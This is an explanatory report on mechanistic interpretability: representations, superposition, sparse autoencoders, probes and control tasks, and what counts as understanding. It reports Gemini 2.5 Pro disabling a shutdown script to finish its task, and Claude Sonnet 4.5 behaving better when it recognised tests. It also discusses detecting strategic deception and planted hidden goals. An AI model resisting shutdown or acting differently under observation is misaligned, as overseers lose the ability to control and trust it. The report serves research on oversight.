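# How adequate are mechanistic interpretability methods for understanding neural network representations?

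## What are representations, and which tools read them?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks' internal computations produce their behaviour. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network does well at some task. People design the procedure but do not choose the weights, and nobody can tell what a network has learned from a list of billions of them. Researchers can feed the network inputs and observe its outputs, which *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls behavioural interpretability. In mechanistic work, researchers examine the weights and the intermediate results between input and output.

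Much of the field studies representations, which are patterns in a network's intermediate results that carry information about something and that the network can use. For instance, a network that writes grammatical English needs some trace of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural by the time it produces the verb. Researchers were studying what form such traces take before the field had its name. Barez and colleagues recount that Geoffrey Hinton discussed in 1986 how a network can spread a concept over many units, and that Jeffrey Elman followed the internal states of a small network in 1991 as it processed a sentence word by word. Most current work concerns the transformer, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

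### From text to activations

A transformer language model takes a text and scores every possible continuation. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of *d* numbers called an embedding. The length *d* stays the same throughout the network. It is 512 in Pythia-70M, a small open model often used in this research, and 1,024 in the larger Pythia-410M. A text of 100 tokens enters Pythia-70M as 100 vectors of 512 numbers each.

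These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks, an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each block adds its result to the vectors it received:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the vectors that enter the layer and h_next for those that leave it. The equations omit a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Because each block only adds to the vectors, the vector at a given position after ten layers equals the original embedding plus the outputs of ten attention blocks and ten MLPs at that position. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treated it as a channel that all the layers share. This view has lasted, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares the stream to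 a shared memory.

Attention moves information between positions in the text. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from every vector. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at the current and earlier positions, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to the stream. Sawant and Krejčí give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". Certain heads match the new "Aunt" with the old one and carry forward what came after it, which makes "Sally" a likely next word.

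The MLP works on each position separately. It computes

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants. The matrix W₁ turns the *d* numbers into a longer list. The function σ then acts on each entry of that list by itself; in the original design it is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. W₂ brings the result back to *d* numbers. The entries of the long middle list, after σ has acted, are the MLP neurons. When the last layer has finished, the model converts the final vector into its scores for the next token, the logits.

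In this report, an activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one position in the input. It may come from the residual stream or from the neurons of an MLP. An activation with n entries is also a point in n-dimensional space, and most of the theory concerns the geometry of that space.

### Features and directions

Researchers want to break activations into individually meaningful pieces, which they call features. Roughly, a feature is a property of the input or the task that the network represents as a separate unit, but an exact definition has proved hard to find. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered several in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Counting any function of the input as a feature would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", although it looks like a mixture of two. Requiring that people understand the property would exclude, say,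 a chemical structure that a protein-folding model had discovered before any chemist did. They settled on defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues instead define a feature as a geometric structure in the network's activation space whose activity predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour connected with that concept.

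The simplest such structure is a direction. According to the linear representation hypothesis, features correspond to directions in activation space, and the length of an activation along a direction gives the strength of the feature. In symbols,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where h is an activation, each φ is a fixed direction (an arrow of length one) and each α is the strength of that feature for the present input. To read a feature's strength from the activation, one takes the dot product φ·h, that is, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The reading is exact only if the other active features lie at right angles to φ.

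The best-known example comes from word embeddings. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as though one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. *Toy Models of Superposition* also offers theoretical reasons to expect networks to represent features as directions. Most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. If an earlier layer has stored a property along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can detect it in one step, using weights that point the same way, whereas a property stored less directly would need further layers to extract. The property itself can be complicated. For example, whether a passage is sarcastic may be a very complicated function of the words. The hypothesis requires only the last step, from the strength of the feature to the activation, to be linear.

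In the strong version of the claim, every concept has a direction, while in the weak version only some do and others may lie along curves or surfaces. Even if only the weak version is true, researchers can use the direction φ of a concept that has one. They replace h with h + cφ while the model runs, where c is a number they choose, and look at how the output changes. Changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations is called steering.

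### Why single neurons are hard to read

There is no reason to expect features in the residual stream to lie along the axes of the space, with each entry in an activation standing for one thing. If we rotated all the vectors in the stream and undid the rotation in the weights that read them, the model would behave identically even though every entry had changed. MLP neurons are different because the ReLU acts on each of them separately, so a rotation would change its effect. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, which makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it.

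Individual neurons sometimes respond to one recognizable feature. For example, many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, respond to curves at a particular angle. Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron elsewhere in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A researcher can't tell from a polysemantic neuron's high activation alone which of these things is present, and switching the neuron off may disturb several functions at once.

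### Superposition

One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than there are dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but if the angles can be slightly off ninety degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with *n*. An active feature then produces a small false reading along other features' directions, which is called interference. Interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because sparse features are seldom active together.

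In 2022 *Toy Models of Superposition* showed this happening in very small networks for which the researchers had made up the features themselves. The input x is a list of feature strengths. Each strength is zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W squeezes the list into a shorter one, h = Wx, and the network then tries to recover the original:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

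Each column of W is the direction the network assigns to one feature, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of constants. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how sparse they were. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. A version of the network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

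A case with three features shows why the ReLU matters. Call the features A, B and C, suppose they are equally important and equally sparse, and give the network two dimensions. The best arrangement for sufficiently sparse features is three arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart. The dot product of two such arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is −0.5. Taking b as zero, the readings follow by arithmetic:

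| Features active at strength 1 | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is present, the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the recovery is perfect. When A and B are both present, each partly cancels the other and comes out at half its true strength, while C correctly comes out as absent. When all three are present, the arrows cancel completely.

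Whether a network benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions depends on how often those features are active together. If each of three features is active independently on 5% of inputs, two or more are active together on about 0.7% of inputs, and the network handles them almost as well as if it had three dimensions. If each is active half the time, two or more are active together on half of all inputs.

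The same triangle shows how superposition would produce polysemantic units. Let A point straight up, B down to the left and C down to the right. The vertical coordinate is then 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, while the horizontal coordinate is 0 for A, −0.87 for B and 0.87 for C. Each coordinate is nonzero for more than one feature, even though each feature has its own direction.

Elhage and colleagues also measured what share of a dimension each feature receives, by dividing the squared length of its arrow by the sum of the squared overlaps of all the arrows with its direction. For the triangle this gives 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds, so the three features together fill the two dimensions. When they trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features clustered at two thirds (triangles), one half (opposite pairs) and two fifths (pentagons). They thought this geometry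 might be partly specific to the toy model and wrote that it was very unclear what carries over to real networks. Researchers still disagree about whether superposition makes neurons polysemantic in large models.

### The sparse autoencoder

If a model does store many sparse features as directions, a researcher who sees only the activations has to work out what the directions are and which few are active for each input. This task is called sparse dictionary learning. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field used it to break natural images into simple components, which resembled the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to.

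A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction belongs to a unit called a latent. Many papers call latents "features", but a latent is learned by the autoencoder and may not match a feature of the model under study.

An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes how strongly each latent is active:

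fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·x + cᵢ)

Here x is an activation taken from the model, wᵢ is the list of encoder weights for latent *i*, and cᵢ is a constant that acts as a threshold when it is negative. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active latents:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_F(x)d_F

The vector x̂ is the reconstruction, dᵢ is the direction of latent *i*, b is a constant vector, and F is the number of latents, usually several times the number of dimensions in x. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity as small as possible on average over a large collection of activations:

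L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the strengths of all active latents, each multiplied by the length ‖dᵢ‖ of its direction. The number λ sets how heavily this penalty is weighted relative to the reconstruction error. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the autoencoder could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match. Some versions prevent this by fixing the length of every direction at one.

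Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct than penalizing the sum of their strengths, but the number changes only in jumps, so training by small adjustments can't use it. Penalizing the sum causes shrinkage, which means that it weakens even latents that ought to be fully active. The TopK rule avoids both problems by dropping the penalty. For each activation, it keeps the *k* largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly. According to Barez and colleagues, commonly reported values of *k* range from 32 to 150.

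Training uses no labels, so the latents start without names. Researchers can name a latent by looking at the texts on which it is most active, or they can have a language model do it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) had a language model write a description of each latent from sample texts, then use the description to predict how active the latent would be on other texts. The latent's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. One latent, described as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", scored 0.55.

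That study, by Cunningham and colleagues, was among the first to apply SAEs to language models. Zeyu Yun and colleagues had used sparse dictionary learning on the residual stream of a language model in 2021, and Lee Sharkey and colleagues then proposed the autoencoder as a way to undo superposition. Cunningham and colleagues trained their SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Weeks later, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. They collected 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on them. They left open whether a model is really composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description of it.

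In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) addressed the worry that the method would work only on models too small to matter by applying it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial product. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each SAE, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 2% of latents in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

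One latent in the largest dictionary was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, though the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers steered the model by holding this latent at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Other groups have since released ready-made SAEs for open models, including Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma 2 and Llama Scope for Meta's Llama 3.1.

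### The families of tools

Sparse autoencoders are one of several families of tools, and these families require different inputs. A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations without changing the model. For example, they might collect activations for thousands of words, label each word as a noun or a verb, and test whether the probe can correctly classify words left out of its training.

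Interventions change the model's activations while it runs. Steering is one kind, and activation patching is another. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run into another and see how the output changes. For example, they might run a model on two sentences that differ only in a name, copy some of the activations from one run into the other, and check whether the predicted name changes.

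Neuron reading takes the network's own neurons as its units and describes each one by the inputs that activate it. Circuit analysis looks for a subset of components, such as attention heads, neurons or latents, and the connections between them that account for a particular behaviour. Weight analysis tries to infer from the weights what a component computes. Verbal decoders are the newest family. They use a language model, often a copy of the one being studied, to describe an activation in ordinary words, and some versions also answer questions about it.

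| Family | What it takes in | What it gives out | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Activations, each with a label for a property chosen in advance | A classifier and its accuracy on new inputs | That a simple function can extract the property, and that the labels capture it |
| Interventions | A running model, and a direction or replacement activations | The change in the model's output | That the altered activations still resemble ones the model could produce, and that the edit changes only what the researcher means to change |
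| Sparse autoencoders | A large unlabelled collection of activations, usually from one layer | A dictionary of directions, and a short list of active latents for each activation | That activations are sums of a few directions out of many |
| Neuron reading | The values of single neurons over many inputs | A description of what makes each neuron active | That single neurons are meaningful units |
| Circuit and weight analysis | The weights, or the components and connections at work in one behaviour | A partial wiring diagram, with a role for each part | That a small part of the network accounts for the behaviour, and that the parts are the right units |
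| Verbal decoders | An activation, sometimes with a question about it | A description or an answer in words | That words can express the content, and that the description comes from the activation and not from a guess |

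## What would count as understanding a representation?

Each family of tools produces its own kind of evidence, such as a probe's accuracy or a change in the model's output. Researchers use several standards to judge whether such evidence amounts to understanding, and a result can meet one but fail another. They may ask whether a probe can decode the information, whether the network uses it, whether the explanation is faithful, complete and unique, whether the explanation predicts behaviour on new inputs, or whether it helps with a practical task more than simpler methods do.

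Suppose researchers run a language model on thousands of short statements, half of them true ("Paris is in France") and half false ("Paris is in Spain"), and record the activation at the last token of each. They subtract the average activation for the false statements from the average for the true ones and call the resulting direction φ. They claim that φ stands for "this statement is true".

### Information, use and error

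The least demanding standard is that the activations carry information about truth. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) adds two criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science. On her account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information to perform its task, and an activation can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. She offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition.

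Harding measures information by how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the label:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here Z is the label (true or false), h is the activation, H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss, the usual measure of its error in training, can't be lower than H(Z | h), so the activations must carry at least H(Z) minus that loss in information about the label. In the example, half the statements are true, so H(Z) is one bit. If a probe's average loss on new statements is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least about 0.8 bits of information about truth.

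That leaves open whether the model uses the information, a problem familiar to neuroscientists. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorized the object.

Harding proposes testing whether a model uses the information by removing it and measuring the model's performance. The edit must make the predictions of every plausible probe for the property less certain, because nobody knows how the later layers read the activation, and the probes represent the ways they might. It must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. Otherwise the model might do worse because the edit damaged something else.

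The model's output must then get worse in a way that fits the property. In one of Harding's examples, a model continues "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the model was using the information that the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two probabilities closer to 50%. A switch to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would not be evidence of this use, because "was" is also singular. Likewise, if a model loses its information about truth, its probabilities for "true" and "false" should become closer to equal, rather than merely shifting to "correct" and "incorrect".

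φ could pass the decoding test and fail this one, if the model works out whether statements are true and its later layers ignore the result. But an edit without effect is ambiguous too, because a network may hold the same information in two places. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to remember which movement to make. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant region in one half of the brain, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both halves, it did not recover before the end of the delay. Either half could keep the plan going and restore it in the other. A researcher who had silenced only one half could have concluded that it was unimportant.

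Harding includes the possibility of error because researchers want to explain a network's failures as well as its successes. Suppose the language model BERT labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can edit the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, without changing other properties, and check whether BERT now rates the sentence as more acceptable. If it does, the original activation misrepresented the word. Similarly, a model might output the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon while its activation lies on the "true" side of φ. If moving the activation to the other side corrects the answer, φ looks like a representation of truth that was wrong in this case.

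But φ might instead track whether people often make a claim. For claims about where cities are, this is nearly the same as whether the claim is true. The activation for the Great Wall claim would then be accurate, because people often make that claim. To tell which property φ tracks, researchers would have to vary one while holding the other fixed. Where they cannot, Harding allows that it may be indeterminate which property the activations represent.

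No experiment can meet her conditions exactly, because nobody can train every plausible probe or control for every other property. She suggests training several probes for each property and comparing the edit with random edits of the same size. The evidence for a representation then comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects two parts of Harding's account. Harding ties representation to a task, so φ could represent truth when the model answers quiz questions but not when it writes a story. The paper argues that this makes the account less general and therefore less explanatory. It also drops the requirement that errors explain failures, because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success within a particular task. However, Harding's narrower claims are easier to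 test. An experiment on quiz questions provides direct evidence about what φ represents in that task, but showing that φ represents truth in general requires evidence from many other settings.

### From an effect to an explanation

Even if removing φ spoils the model's answers, researchers know only that φ matters to them. Hu and colleagues distinguish this causal relevance from causal role, which is the particular job a component does. φ might stand for truth, or it might stand for the intention to answer "yes". The two accounts make different predictions if researchers take a true statement, push its activation towards the "false" side of φ, and ask the model two questions:

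| | "Is this statement true?" | "Is this statement false?" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | Yes | No |
| After the edit, if φ stands for truth | No | Yes |
| After the edit, if φ stands for answering "yes" | No | No |

A researcher who asked only "Is this statement true?" could not choose between them.

The effect of an edit also depends on how the rest of the network responds. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers switch off attention heads, later components can partly compensate, by amounts that vary with the input. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, while permanently damaging the same region disrupts it only temporarily. The sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so the size of its effect does not measure only what the region itself does.

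They argue more broadly that interpretability has many tools but no explicit rules for what each tool's results establish. They propose that researchers ask which object explains the behaviour (a neuron, a direction, a circuit or something larger), whether the network uses the information found there, what role the object plays, how the different roles depend on one another, and what stays the same when the task or the network changes. At each step, researchers should also check how much the answer depends on the measurement method. One study need not answer all of these questions, and a later answer may mean revisiting an earlier one. The proposal is about reasoning, includes no new experiment, and sets no threshold for sufficient evidence. It is most useful for identifying which step a claim has skipped.

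Full understanding would also require the explanation to be faithful, complete and unique. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that this idea is well defined because neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. They reserve the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work that produces causal, falsifiable explanations. Anyone who doubts that every network contains an implicit explanation will also doubt that an account always has something to be faithful to.

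A faithful account of φ could still be incomplete. It might explain how the later layers turn φ into an answer but not how the earlier layers classified the statement as true or false. It also might not be unique. Two teams that start from different sets of statements might find directions 40 degrees apart that both pass every test so far. Hu and colleagues report a similar pattern in sparse autoencoders. When researchers train several on the same model, individual latents may differ between runs while the subspaces they occupy recur. If truth follows this pattern, its stable representation might be a plane that contains both directions, and "φ stands for truth" would be too specific. For some methods, theorists have proved that incompatible explanations fit the same evidence.

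### Prediction and practical benefit

An explanation should also hold for inputs that weren't used to find it. If φ stands for truth, "Paris is not in Spain" should fall on the "true" side. But a direction fitted to simple affirmative sentences might track only whether two names are associated. It would then classify all the original statements correctly but misclassify the negated one.

A direction that passes this test may still have little practical use. Suppose φ classifies 95% of new statements correctly and the model, when asked directly, gets 97% right. Asking the model is then the better way to check facts. φ would be useful if the model sometimes asserted statements it represented as false, because its answers would then be unreliable and its activations might reveal the falsehoods.

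Comparisons with simpler methods are central to the programme of Neel Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation without examining its activations.

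### What researchers are aiming for

Researchers also differ over how much understanding they need. The most demanding aim is full reverse engineering, and in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao describes the goal as fully understanding how neural networks work. He argues that a mechanistic account makes it much easier to tell what is going on, and that the field has made plenty of progress towards simpler and more rigorously faithful circuits.

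In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, the company Goodfire describes a similar ambition to understand how representations form, trace problems to their causes, and repair them with precise edits, much as a programmer debugs an application. The essay's main reason for optimism is that researchers can record every activation in a network and repeat an experiment as often as their resources allow, whereas biologists work with imperfect measurements. It also concedes that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour can ultimately be explained. Even when researchers know every number in a network, the problems of role and uniqueness remain.

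Nanda used to hope for full reverse engineering. By July 2025, he was defending a partial aim, telling Rob Wiblin in an interview that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be a real help alongside other safeguards. In his December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he explained that his team had changed course. The team's written account gives disappointing progress as one reason and lists obstacles that showed no sign of going away, including superposition, the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders, and self-repair, which makes interventions harder to interpret. The team had also made sparse autoencoders a lower priority after poor results on practical tasks.

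The DeepMind team judges its methods by proxy tasks rather than by full understanding. These are measurable problems on today's models that stand in for goals concerning future ones. Success on them should make researchers more confident that they are approaching the real goal. A proxy task can itself test understanding. In one study, some researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to discover it. The team warns that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

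The team's leading example comes from Anthropic. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0%, partly because it had become much better at recognizing tests. Jack Lindsey's group had only a very partial understanding of the model, but they built a steering direction for awareness of being tested from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted this direction, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

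This is an impressive practical result because it revealed behaviour that the ordinary tests had missed, but it is weaker evidence about what the direction represents. The DeepMind team calls side effects of the intervention a core difficulty, and reports that several other steering directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it behave worse. Researchers who want to know why these directions differ still face the questions about role and control raised by Harding and by Hu and colleagues.

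*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by a DeepMind team, calls reverse engineering one bet among several. The team does not ask others to abandon it, but wants it judged by what it achieves on tasks, unlike researchers who value a faithful explanation for its own sake. In the comments, one reader objected that nobody could have planned the most important discoveries around their expected uses, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps.

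In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defined the company's goal in terms of coverage, saying that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the longer run, he hoped for a check-up like a brain scan, with a high chance of revealing tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses in safeguards, and much else. He was willing to bet strongly that the field would get there within five to ten years. He also estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, whereas Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. By those figures, the company had found at most about 3% of the model's features, assuming that latents are features and that a model has a definite number of them.

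In an October 19, 2026 update to its public roadmap, Anthropic wrote that interpretability methods had become an important part of how it assesses its models' alignment. This is the company's own account, and a method can be important to an assessment without reliably detecting most problems.

### Finding a problem and ruling one out

A target such as Amodei's contains two tasks, one much harder than the other. To show that a model has a harmful representation, researchers need only one example. They can find it by luck, with a tool that misses most of the model's representations, and then confirm it by other means. For instance, one well-tested case in which the model asserts something it represents as false would establish that it can lie.

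To show that no such case exists, researchers would need to know that they have found every way the model represents falsehood, and that φ keeps its meaning on untested inputs, including a rare phrase that might trigger the behaviour. Spot checks can't establish either. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël objects that the more thorough alternative, checking that every type of feature in the model is safe, is very poorly specified. Current dictionaries are also incomplete. Those of Templeton and colleagues left up to 35% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations unexplained.

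Finding every harmful representation in a model is much harder than finding one. Suppose a model contains ten, and a scan has a 90% chance of detecting each, independently of the others. The scan will almost certainly find at least one, but it has only about a 35% chance of finding all ten.

A clean scan is some evidence that a model has no hidden problem, but how strong that evidence is depends on how often the method misses problems. If there is a 10% chance that a model has a single hidden problem, and the scan never raises a false alarm, a method that catches 90% of such problems lowers the chance to about 1% when the scan is clean. A method that catches only 30% lowers it to about 7%, and anyone who took that result as proof of safety would be badly overconfident. Barez and colleagues list this kind of false confidence, based on partial or mistaken understanding, among the risks of using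 interpretability for safety. Researchers can measure the miss rate directly for problems they have planted, but a problem that arose in ordinary training may look quite different inside the model.

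## What does it prove that a concept can be decoded from activations?

If a probe can accurately predict a concept from activations on new inputs, the activations carry information about that concept, but the network may not use it. Part of the probe's accuracy may come from what it has memorized.

### Training and scoring a probe

Researchers run the model on labelled inputs and save the activation h from one layer for each of them. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe then computes

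p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

where w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, b is a constant, and p is the probability that the probe gives to "yes". The dot product w·h measures how far the activation lies along a single direction, and the rest of the formula turns this into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to lower the average of −log p over the "yes" examples and −log(1 − p) over the "no" examples. If the property has more than two values, the probe learns a separate w and b for each value and picks the one with the highest score. A nonlinear probe adds a layer or two of neurons between h and the answer, so it can also find properties that no single direction separates.

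The probe is scored on examples left out of its training. The score may be accuracy or AUROC, which is the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Control tasks

A probe's high accuracy can be misleading when the label depends heavily on something easy to recognize. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, many words nearly always have the same tag. A probe that can identify a word from its activation could memorize each word's usual tag, even if the network had computed nothing about grammar.

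Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence, and "ran" as a plural noun. They then trained the same kind of probe on these random tags. The network can't have learned them, so the probe can succeed only by recognizing words and memorizing their tags. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

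They tested probes on ELMo, a language model that predates the current transformer-based systems, using about 40,000 training sentences. The results for its first layer were, in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

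The large nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. It could have reached most of its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags by memorizing words, so that accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a large nonlinear probe did better on the control (93.0%) than on the real labels (92.3%).

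The control also changed how ELMo's layers compared. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer (96.6%) than on the first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4 points. When Hewitt and Liang replaced the two layers with an untrained network that received the same word embeddings, the probe still reached 96.3% accuracy, but its selectivity was only 20.6 points. By accuracy alone, the trained second layer was barely better than the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the untrained network rely on word identity, whereas probes on the second layer must rely more on something ELMo learned.

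*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best solution is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that accuracy on random tags measures only the probe's ability to memorize. It reports that this accuracy fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with one with random weights.

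Hewitt and Liang's results support that second criticism. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the linear probe's accuracy on random tags, which was 75.7% with the untrained network, 71.2% with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with its second. Since the type of probe didn't change, the differences must come from the activations. Selectivity is therefore most useful for choosing between probes on the same activations, and harder to interpret when comparing layers or models.

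Researchers still use control tasks, but now tailor them to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to separate activations that led to success on a task from those that led to failure. Success was more common at some positions in the text than at others, so a probe could have done well by detecting position alone. One control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but broke any other link between activations and success. The real probes' AUROC was higher than these controls' by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, and all 50 probes outperformed their controls.

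In small artificial tasks, the accuracy gap between real and control probes can be almost as wide as possible. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports at least 99.97% accuracy for real probes on a task about whether a count is odd or even, while control probes stayed at 50%. On a task with nested brackets, the real probes reached 100% and the controls about 24%. Results like these make it very unlikely that the accuracy comes entirely from the probe's own ability to learn the task.

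### Information that the network does not use

Activations contain a lot of information that the network doesn't use, because each layer passes on traces of the input whether or not later layers need them. For example, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) could decode the value of one input from a network's next-to-last layer with at least 98% accuracy before they had trained the network.

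One can also easily build a network in which a decodable property provably has no effect on the output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes adding a neuron to a hidden layer with any incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. If this neuron is active exactly when a text mentions Paris, a probe could detect mentions of Paris perfectly, but deleting the neuron would not change the output for any input.

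Unused dimensions are common in neural networks, though nobody puts them there on purpose. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a network with two yes-or-no outputs, each computed linearly from the last hidden layer. Only two dimensions of that layer can affect the outputs, however many it has, but a probe can read from any of the layer's dimensions.

### Strong and weak features

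Researchers often study activations without choosing a concept in advance. They look for the patterns that account for most of the variation and assume that these matter most. In 2024, Lampinen and colleagues tested this assumption in networks where they knew which features mattered.

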